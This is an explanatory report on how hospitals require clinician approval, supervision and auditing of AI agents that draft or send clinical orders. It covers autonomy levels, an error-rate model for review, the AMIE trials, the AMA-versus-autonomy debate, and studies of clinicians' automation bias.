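# Human sign-off for AI agents in clinical care: approval, supervision, shutdown and the limits of autonomy

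## Clinical AI agents, orders, notes and signatures

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a clinical goal and can act through tools such as the electronic health record or a prescribing network. Hospitals use these systems mainly to summarise charts and draft notes. In a few places, including prescribing pilots in Utah, an agent can also renew a patient's medicine. Medicine already keeps a person answerable for each step of care through the signature of a licensed clinician. Sign-off means the clinician's recorded approval of an order or note, including taking responsibility for it. Hospitals and regulators now have to decide how much of an agent's work needs sign-off, when it is needed, and what it is worth when the clinician did little of the work.

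### How an agent differs from a risk score and a chatbot

Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. Her home readings over the past month average 152 over 94, well above the target her doctor set. A risk score uses her age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history to estimate her chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, say 9%, but someone has to decide what to do about it. A chatbot can explain the estimate or list the usual next drugs, but it responds only when a user types a question.

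An agent starts from a goal, such as bringing a patient's blood pressure down to target. It opens her record, finds the home readings, checks that her last blood test showed normal kidney function, and sees that the dose hasn't changed in the past year. It then drafts a note, a prescription for 20 milligrams, and a request for a repeat blood test in two weeks. If the hospital has connected it to the pharmacy network, it could also send the prescription.

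The language model in such a system usually doesn't act directly. It writes a structured request, and surrounding software called the harness executes it and returns the result to the model for the next step (Ahn, 2026, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*). The harness also defines what the agent may do without asking, so whether the agent can send the woman's prescription or only prepare it is a setting, and the same model can be used either way. The choice of tools also affects accuracy. Ahn cites an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built clinical calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents running on GPT models.

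Writers disagree about what a system must do to count as an agent. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, define an agent as a system that follows the patient's data continuously, plans and takes or proposes actions, and learns from clinicians' corrections and from outcomes. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, requires only that it plan towards a goal, use tools and adapt to intermediate results, with memory optional. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States and found no shared meaning of "agentic". They argue that this vagueness lets each party hold someone else responsible for a failure. For sign-off, what a system is allowed to do matters more than whether it is called an agent. As Ahn points out,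 an agent that picks among approved calculators poses very different risks from one that writes orders, even if a vendor calls both agents.

### Degrees of autonomy

Five degrees of autonomy cover most of what follows: an agent can read, draft, prepare items for signature, act with later review, or act alone. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a similar scale, from A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The table applies the five degrees to the woman with high blood pressure and gives the nearest Liu and Liu level for each.

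| Degree | What the agent does | What the clinician does | Nearest level in Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Summarises her readings, drugs and blood tests | Makes the decision and writes everything | A0, informational support |
| Draft | Writes a note that proposes a higher dose | Edits and signs the note, enters the prescription | A1, advisory support |
| Prepare for signature | Fills in the prescription, ready to send | Signs, changes or rejects it | A2, human-confirmed execution |
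| Act with later review | Sends the prescription, within fixed limits | Reviews the case, or a sample of cases, afterwards | A3, bounded delegated action |
| Act alone | Adjusts her treatment over months | Reviews no individual cases as a matter of routine | A4, adaptive autonomous management |

The fit is loose at the higher levels. A system is A3 if nobody authorises the particular case at the time, whether or not a clinician looks at it later.

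Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on their ladder. The first is between A1 and A2, where the agent begins to prepare things that a system can execute. A sentence in a note proposing 20 milligrams does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas a pended order (an order held in the record until an authorised person signs it) needs only one click to go to the pharmacy. The second is between A2 and A3, where that click is no longer needed. Most of the argument about human sign-off concerns the second boundary, but the first deserves more attention than it gets, because a clinician is likely to look over a finished prescription more quickly than a blank form.

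A single agent can operate at several levels of autonomy, so Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action within its workflow rather than the whole product. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) describe a hypothetical agent that monitors the blood tests of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. The agent sends alerts on its own but needs a human's consent before any change of dose. Giving the whole agent one grade would hide this difference, which matters to the patient. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task.

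### Where hospitals stood in late 2026

In American hospitals, most agents still only read and draft. The clearest evidence with a date attached is from August 2026, when Epic, the record company with 43.7% of the acute-care market, presented its AI products to customers. *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that more than 300 healthcare organisations use Epic's AI summaries of patient records. A charting tool listens to the conversation between clinician and patient, drafts the note and sets up other documentation for the clinician to review; 11 health systems use its version for bedside nurses. Early adopters had Agent Factory, Epic's platform for hospitals to build their own agents without writing code, and wide release was due in 2027. These are Epic's own figures for features in use, many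 of which would not meet a strict definition of an agent.

HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes "autonomous" agents at two health systems, but the term overstates their role in clinical decisions. At Advocate Health, one agent summarises a patient's history for the pharmacist verifying a medication order, and others handle parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. At ECU Health in North Carolina, agents summarise records for transfer nurses and for discharge planning. ECU Health says the transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. The scheduling and messaging agents act on administrative matters, while a pharmacist, nurse or case manager still makes the decision in clinical tasks.

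Epic planned to take its charting tool a step beyond documentation in 2026 by having it also prepare relevant orders from the conversation, according to *What Epic is signaling for 2026* (Becker's Hospital Review). Epic's agents have also been able to perform tasks in other companies' applications since October, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026).

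Survey estimates of AI use depend on what is counted. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI of some kind. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* reports research from January 2026 in which 43% of responding health-system executives were piloting or testing agents and only 3% were using them in live workflows. Microsoft sells such tools and helped run the survey. The 3% figure predates most of Epic's releases, so the share is probably higher now. Evidence of benefit lags behind use. Ardic, writing in November, found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care.

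### What a signature does

An order is an instruction to provide care, such as a prescription, a test or a referral. When the woman's doctor signs the new prescription, the record system checks it against her allergies and other drugs and sends it to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks it again before dispensing. A note records what the clinician found, thought and planned, and doesn't directly cause any care. The next clinician relies on it, an insurer pays based on it, and a court may read it years later. An error in a note can therefore do harm long after the visit, when someone else acts on it in good faith.

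Who may sign depends on licence, state or national law, and the privileges the hospital grants. Physicians can sign almost any order within their competence. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can sign many of the same orders, with limits that vary by state. Registered nurses sign their own notes and carry out orders, but they generally cannot prescribe in the United States. In the United Kingdom, nurses and pharmacists can prescribe if they have an additional qualification. For controlled drugs such as opioids, American rules also require prescribers to prove their identity with two separate factors when signing electronically. Assistants and nurses may "pend" an order, which means filling it in for someone else to sign. Hospitals used pended orders long before AI could prepare them.

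A signature releases an action, records who decided on it, and assigns responsibility for the decision. With an ordinary prescription, all three happen at once, but in everyday practice they are often separated. A doctor who telephones an order to a ward releases the action verbally and signs hours later. A senior physician who countersigns a trainee's note accepts responsibility for care already given. With an AI agent, they can be separated in a new way, because a clinician can release an order and answer for it without having done the reasoning that the record attributes to them.

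The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a briefing for an American Medical Association meeting, notes that legal and professional standards still hold physicians responsible for clinical decisions, even when AI informed them. It is harder to say how courts might divide the blame for a particular injury.

### The human arrangements behind the proposals

Proposals for supervising AI borrow heavily from how medicine supervises people. The most familiar model is the supervision of trainees. A medical student may write an order, but it takes effect only when a physician signs it. A resident, who has a medical degree and is training in a specialty, can usually sign orders that take effect at once, while the attending physician reviews the patient on rounds and countersigns the note. Supervision loosens task by task as the trainee shows competence, so a resident trusted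 to prescribe blood-pressure drugs may still need a supervisor in the room for a first lumbar puncture. Under the same approach, an AI agent would gain autonomy in each task by performing it well.

Under a standing order, by contrast, physicians make the judgement in advance. The medical staff approve a protocol, and a nurse then acts on it for every patient who meets the criteria, for instance by giving a flu vaccine or recording a heart tracing when someone arrives with chest pain. American hospitals that take part in Medicare must have medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders approve such protocols and review them regularly, and a responsible practitioner must still authenticate each resulting order in the patient's record. British patient group directions serve a similar purpose for the supply of medicines. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a written rule, such as "double the lisinopril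 if the average is above 140 and potassium is normal", that software could apply repeatedly after clinicians had approved it once.

Collaborative practice agreements leave more room for judgement. A physician and a pharmacist sign a document that lets the pharmacist start, adjust or stop certain drugs for certain patients, and managing blood pressure is one of the most common uses. A good agreement specifies the drugs, the blood-test limits, when the pharmacist must send the patient back to the physician and how the physician will review the work. Many American states require similar agreements between physicians and nurse practitioners, and some of those states set how many charts the physician must review. These agreements are the closest precedent for an AI agent that acts within limits and has its work reviewed later.

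The comparison is imperfect, however. A pharmacist under an agreement has trained for years, holds a licence that a board can take away, and can recognise the patient who meets every criterion but still should not have the drug. An agent has no licence to lose, and its makers have to test for each task whether it can recognise that patient. An agent's mistakes can also affect more people. A pharmacist with a mistaken belief about potassium might affect a few dozen people before a colleague objects, while an agent with the same fault repeats the error at every site that runs it.

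### Approving, watching and auditing

Each of these arrangements involves the human at one of three points. Under prospective review, a clinician approves every action before it takes effect. Alternatively, a clinician watches the agent work and can step in. Under retrospective review, a clinician checks every case or a sample afterwards. People often call all three "human in the loop", but the Digital Medicine Society warns that this phrase describes a position in the workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Meaningful oversight depends on whether the clinician has the time, information and authority to question the output.

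Prospective review is the only one of the three that can stop the first wrong prescription, provided the reviewer spots the error. It requires a clinician's attention for every case, including the great majority where nothing is wrong. Watching takes less attention, but it works only if there is a delay between the agent's decision and its effect, and somebody is looking during that delay. There is time to intervene when a dose change waits four hours before it goes to the pharmacy, but almost none when a pump delivers a drug within seconds.

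Auditing can reveal repeated errors that case-by-case approval hides, though it comes too late for the first patient. Suppose the agent raises lisinopril without a recent potassium result in one case out of fifty. A doctor who signs ten of its prescriptions a week may see the error once in five weeks and attribute it to something unusual in that patient's record. An auditor reviewing a thousand cases sees about twenty such errors together. The harm from the delay depends on the drug and the patient. A doctor can usually reverse a modest increase in lisinopril within days, but cannot undo an injection of concentrated potassium.

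## Approval before an AI-drafted order takes effect

Prospective review is the easiest human check for a hospital to adopt because record systems already handle pended orders. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object in *Clinician in the loop* that this advice rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after their patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors.

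### From the chart to the pharmacy

For the woman taking lisinopril, the process starts when the agent collects her home readings, her drug list and her latest blood tests. A mistake here carries into every later step. The record may omit a potassium supplement she buys at the supermarket, or the agent may lose a fact it was given. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical interviews. AMIE rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely because it had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen. The chart can also be misleading. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports two patients whose recorded reason for a visit differed from what they wanted to discuss.

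The agent then drafts an order based on what it has found, in her case 20 milligrams of lisinopril and a repeat blood test in two weeks. The reviewer can see a wrong dose on the screen, but omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of the missing item unprompted. When independent physicians graded treatment plans for Vedadi and colleagues, they found that few plans sent a patient to more urgent care needlessly, but several failed to do so when they should have. Plans written by human clinicians had the same weakness.

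The record system's automatic checks can catch problems that somebody wrote a rule for, but not an allergy that nobody entered. A second language model can look for less predictable faults. AMIE's designers used one to check each message for medical advice, and on test dialogues it agreed with medical students' labels about 96% of the time. At that rate, a service that sends thousands of messages a day would have about 40 disagreements per 1,000 messages.

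The clinician should then see the order with the evidence for it: the month's average pressure, the date and result of the last potassium test, and a link to each source. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists several ways attention fails at this point. People grow less vigilant when a system is almost always right, and they look less hard at a suggestion that fits what they already suspected. Under time pressure, they also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who expects better teaching about AI in medical schools to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and says that rushed, poorly funded clinics have the least room for careful review. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians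 returned to Brodeur and colleagues, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's interview before seeing the patient, in a clinic where research staff had to email the transcripts.

Signing, editing and rejecting an order take different amounts of effort. Signing takes one click, while rejecting may mean writing an explanation, phoning the patient and starting a new order. Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. If she overrules the tool, she has to document why, reassure the patient and accept the blame if the tool was right. Accepting its output is easier, even though it may lead to a needless biopsy. Editing can also introduce errors, for example if a doctor misreads the chart and changes a dose from 20 milligrams to 40.

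A pharmacist may still query the prescription. The pharmacist can see the drug, the dose and other prescriptions the pharmacy has filled, but often not the blood tests or the agent's reasoning, and may call a doctor who barely remembers the order. Both checks are also weaker if the doctor signs quickly, expecting the pharmacist to look, and the pharmacist then dispenses because a doctor has signed.

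### When approval lowers the error rate

Whether approval makes orders safer depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the agent's orders that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct orders that the reviewer spoils, for instance by cancelling an increase the patient needed. After review, the wrong orders are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer created:

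final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is *e*, so review lowers it only if e·c > (1 − e)·f, that is, if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. The table shows this for 10,000 orders, using values invented for illustration. The reviewer catches 40% of errors in every row.

| Agent's error rate (e) | Correct orders spoiled (f) | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong after review |
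|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 (2.18%) |
| 2% | 0.5% | 200 | 80 | 49 | 169 (1.69%) |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 56 (0.56%) |

With the values in the top row, approval leaves patients slightly worse off than no review, even though the reviewer catches 80 mistakes. Halving *f* makes approval better than no review. For an agent with a 2% error rate, approval breaks even when *f* is about 0.8%, meaning that approval spoils about one in every 120 correct orders.

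A more accurate agent is harder for a reviewer to improve on. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it become more likely to introduce an error than to find one (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). In the table's bottom row, the reviewer adds about five times as many errors as the agent made. To avoid adding more errors than they catch, a reviewer of that agent could spoil no more than one correct order in 2,500.

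This argument assumes that *f* stays the same while *e* falls, and it may not. Doctors who see that an agent is nearly always right will probably overrule it less often, so they will spoil fewer good orders but also catch fewer bad ones. A hospital can't work out the balance from the agent's accuracy alone and would have to measure *c* and *f* with its own staff. The formula also leaves out how often doctors make mistakes without AI. If they got 5% of such orders wrong, every row in the table would be an improvement, with or without review.

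Errors also differ in severity, and a simple count gives a missed kidney problem the same weight as a month's delay in raising a dose. Multiplying each side of the condition by the harm involved corrects for this. Approval then reduces harm if e·c·H₁ > (1 − e)·f·H₂, where H₁ is the average harm of the errors the reviewer catches and H₂ is the average harm of the errors the reviewer adds. In the top row, approval is still worthwhile if the 80 caught errors are on average more than about 1.2 times as harmful as the 98 added ones. That is quite plausible if the reviewer stops doses that would injure a kidney and, when mistaken, only leaves some patients on their old dose for a few more weeks. Approval can also lower the error rate without stopping the dangerous errors. If ten of the agent's 200 errors are dangerous and the 80 the reviewer catches are all trivial, then with an *f* of 0.5% the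 error rate falls to 1.69% but all ten dangerous orders go through, so a single catch rate is a poor measure of a reviewer.

*Humanwashing* (2026) and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describe a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person improved results where people outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI outperformed people. These averages cover many kinds of task, so they don't show whether a doctor should approve a blood-pressure prescription, but they are evidence against assuming that adding a doctor automatically makes care safer.

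### Guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues designed a version of AMIE around human approval and tested it against human clinicians working under the same rules. This version, Guardrailed AMIE, interviews patients by text but may not give them individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or any recommendation specific to that patient. It takes a history, asks further questions to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. A screening model checks every reply and has up to three attempts to remove any advice. When the interview ends, another component writes a clinical note with an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

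Later, a physician opens the case on a screen that the team designed with ten practising doctors. It shows the transcript, note and draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nobody has to watch the interview live. Doctors have much more to do at some earlier services. At the telehealth company Alan, for example, a doctor must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes.

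The test used a format from medical exams, in which actors play patients with scripted conditions. It covered 60 conditions, half of which British guidance expects physician associates to manage on their own. Actors played each scenario once each with AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each of the two human groups had 20 members. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 more graded the results.

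| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
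| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

AMIE also asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Its notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as theirs. An AI grader, not a physician, scored the leading diagnoses and the coverage of next steps.

The reviewers had less effect than the overall scores suggest. Their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The same reviewers helped the human groups more often, as the formula predicts for weaker drafts. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of this could be regression to the mean, because a draft that starts with a high score has more room to fall than to rise. The edits did improve the follow-up arrangements in AMIE's plans. In interviews and case reviews,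 the team also found that reviewers consistently corrected invented details and often added tests or more urgent care. If one of those additions prevented a death, it would outweigh many small losses in diagnostic score, but the study could not measure that. Independent graders considered only half of the final decisions on AMIE's cases appropriate, although reviewers had accepted 93.3% of its messages. The graders most often objected to how the reviewers had edited the message.

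Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though the saving is uncertain because the figures come from separate studies. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. Reviewers found the editing tiring and wanted options besides sending the message or requesting a consultation, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

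The human groups had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice during a consultation. The human groups' lower scores are therefore weak evidence of how those clinicians would perform in their own practices. The reviewers had no training either, so the study may understate the value of review. All the consultations were typed, with actors and scripted answers, and Google's parent company paid for the study. The study is good evidence that AI can take a history and wait for approval, but weaker evidence that approval improved the result.

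Google's next study used real patients and a different form of supervision. Brodeur and colleagues had AMIE interview 100 adults before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic in 2025, and this version could tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if harm seemed likely, but none had to be stopped. Supervisors spoke to the patient three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of the 98 cases that reached an appointment. Graders rated its treatment plans, which neither patients nor doctors saw, about as safe as the doctors' plans but less practical and less cost-effective. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Having a physician watch every conversation also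 takes more physician time than it saves, so this arrangement suits a trial better than routine care.

### The case for requiring approval

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the most prominent defender of physicians' role in these decisions. In June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including those that prescribe, to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). That wording might allow a physician to set the rules in advance, as with a standing order. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, is firmer, saying in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". The American College of Physicians (2026) has also asked Utah's medical board to preserve physician oversight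 in its prescribing pilot.

The simplest argument for approval is that reviewers catch mistakes before they reach a patient. Most of the trial evidence on AI-assisted prescribing also comes from systems that keep a clinician in charge. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop on autonomous care in November 2025. Its report cites randomised trials in which tools that inform clinicians, or need their approval, improved adherence to blood-pressure guidelines and modestly lowered blood pressure. It describes prescribing without clinician oversight as still hypothetical. Advocates of autonomy can fairly answer that these trials compared AI plus approval with ordinary care, so they don't show that the approval caused the improvements.

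Doctors may also know things that the agent doesn't. Whyte, objecting to AI decisions without physician oversight, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". The woman's own doctor might remember that she nearly fainted on a higher dose years ago, or that she can't get time off work for blood tests. Brodeur and colleagues' finding on practicality supports this argument, although their doctors had met the patients in person or by video, while AMIE had only a typed conversation. The advantage is smaller when the person approving the order doesn't know the patient and has the same chart as the agent. Even in that clinic, patients with urgent problems often saw whichever doctor was free.

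Approval also gives the patient someone to hold to account. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published with the Digital Medicine Society, accepts that medical practice must change with the technology. Southwick reports that it still holds physicians responsible for weighing evidence, risks and the patient's goals. Critics say that a clinician's sign-off isn't enough. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for an AI system's safety from its developer to the doctor, who didn't build it and often can't see how it works. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure and automation bias often make such review merely symbolic.

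Both criticisms could equally be reasons for hospitals to do approval properly rather than drop it. Duke Health's *Comment* sets out four conditions under which a clinician's judgement can protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A hospital that gives a doctor 200 pended orders at the end of a shift does not meet the time condition, whatever its oversight policy.

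Patients' expectations also matter. Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency department and have a language model treat them. Emanuel, who argues the other side, concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Some of the 20 patients whom Brodeur and colleagues interviewed about AMIE liked it for primary care questions but not for emergencies, and worried about how it would handle complex or risky problems. These expectations are a good reason to tell patients who made a decision, but a weaker reason to require a two-second signature, which could leave a patient believing that a doctor had considered the case.

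### The capacity case against it

The main argument against mandatory approval is that some patients have no doctor to give it. Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote a proposal with Emanuel and the physician Robert Wachter for licensing clinical AI. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, he describes two ways AI could address the clinician shortage. It can help existing clinicians see more patients, but he says this gain is "capped by clinician supply" and warns that the extra patients may worsen burnout. Or it can handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision, which he considers the only way to really expand capacity.

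The time needed to review each case limits how many patients a doctor can cover. Suppose a full consultation takes 20 minutes, so a doctor sees three patients an hour. If reviewing an AI-led consultation takes 40% less time, as in the AMIE study, the doctor can cover five. That is a useful gain, but it won't staff a rural clinic that has lost all its doctors. To cover 30 patients an hour, the doctor would have to cut each review to two minutes, and would probably miss more errors. If an agent instead settled nine in ten cases by itself and referred the rest, one doctor could cover 30 patients an hour and still spend 20 minutes with each patient referred. The agent would have to recognise which patients needed the doctor.

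About 120 million American adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four has it under control, according to PHTI, even though the drugs are cheap and effective. Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted regulators to compare autonomous AI with the care people actually receive, which follows guidelines only about half the time and for some patients means no treatment. PHTI's report adds that humans can't review every message or reasoning step of mental health chatbots at scale. This is less of an objection to approving prescriptions, because an agent produces far fewer of them. Utah officials have made a similar argument about access, citing rural areas where clinicians are already stretched.

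Emanuel and three co-authors went further in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect AI alone to do many cognitive tasks in medicine better than doctors, with or without AI, and to be ready for some, perhaps many, real workflows by 2030. If they are right, requiring approval delays care and makes decisions worse. As Medical Economics recounts, they cite a test on complex published cases in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time, while a group of 20 physicians did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of those cases. They also cite a 2023 randomised trial in diabetes, where patients reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. They argue that doctors would make such systems worse because of algorithm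 aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to overrule a machine even after learning that it is more accurate. Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in the question. Neal Khosla runs the virtual clinic Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven", because most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. The essay acknowledges this limit. Emanuel answers that unsettled rules on liability, regulation and payment are delaying the real-world studies that could resolve the question. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) sensibly notes that AI alone can beat people who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but that those tasks, like licensing exams, isolate one part of a doctor's work. Whyte similarly replies that he doesn't regard performing a diagnostic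 test as practising medicine.

Supporters of licensing disagree about how far to go. Wachter, Bergman's co-author, has argued in a book that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", a view the JAMA essay sets out to refute. Eric Bressman, also at Pennsylvania, favours treating AI more like a clinician with a licence and a supervisor. But in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, writing about a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without sign-off, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) thought independent practice might still be a stretch. Bressman also warns that clinicians may lose skills, or never acquire them, if AI does the work. Bergman's own example is more cautious than his general argument. He imagines an AI in a rural clinic that has passed the medical licensing exams and a supervised trial period. Even then, its first licence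 might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

The capacity argument is strongest where approval means a long wait. If the woman's doctor can review the pended order this afternoon, approval delays her treatment by only a few hours and might catch a missing potassium test. But if the nearest doctor has no time for six weeks, her blood pressure stays at 152 over 94 until then. The error formula doesn't count that delay, which could do more harm than the errors a reviewer would catch when the treatment is as well understood as a modest increase in lisinopril. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, a six-week wait would instead be a reason to find her a doctor sooner.

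## How well clinicians catch an AI's mistakes

A hospital can't tell from everyday practice what share of an AI's errors its reviewers catch, because it doesn't know how many errors they approved. Researchers instead give clinicians AI output with known errors and count how many they correct. In the two recent experiments most similar to checking an agent's work, doctors corrected about a third of the errors. Clinicians also discard a fair amount of correct output.

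### Errors planted in drafts and advice

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment most like signing an agent's work, a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these faulty replies. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The sample was small, with all 20 doctors from one hospital system, and doctors may read a prescription more carefully than a message. But more than a fifth of the replies were faulty, so these doctors had far more errors to notice than the users of a good agent would.

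*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them got unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These scores average all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, it can't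 show whether training helped, but it does show that trained doctors were still easy to mislead.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer given by CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before CORA's advice to 82.6% after it. The published counts also show how well the doctors reviewed CORA's answers.

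| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| All | 736 | 608 | 128 |

When CORA was wrong, the doctors ended with the right answer 34% of the time (*c* in the error formula). That figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it despite CORA's wrong advice in 65% of cases. When CORA was right, the doctors ended with the wrong answer about 10% of the time (*f* in the formula). They did much better with CORA than without it, but CORA alone would have scored higher, at 87.5%.

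The citations strongly influenced these results. When doctors judged that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did support it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. Many of the misleading passages probably covered the right disease or drug but didn't settle the question. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so a doctor already inclined to agree with CORA may have rated its sources generously. Still, the result suggests a risk in approval screens that link each order to its evidence. The links let a doctor check the order, but they may also reassure one who only glances at them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians named citations of literature and guidelines as the main reason for trusting an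 AI agent in 119 of 265 responses.

### Wrong marks on scans

Researchers have studied automation bias in radiology for much longer. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

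Experience protected readers more fully in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when they read alone and 23.3% when they saw the mark. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. The study had only ten such scans and three readers in each group, so it can't establish that experts are immune to the AI's mistakes.

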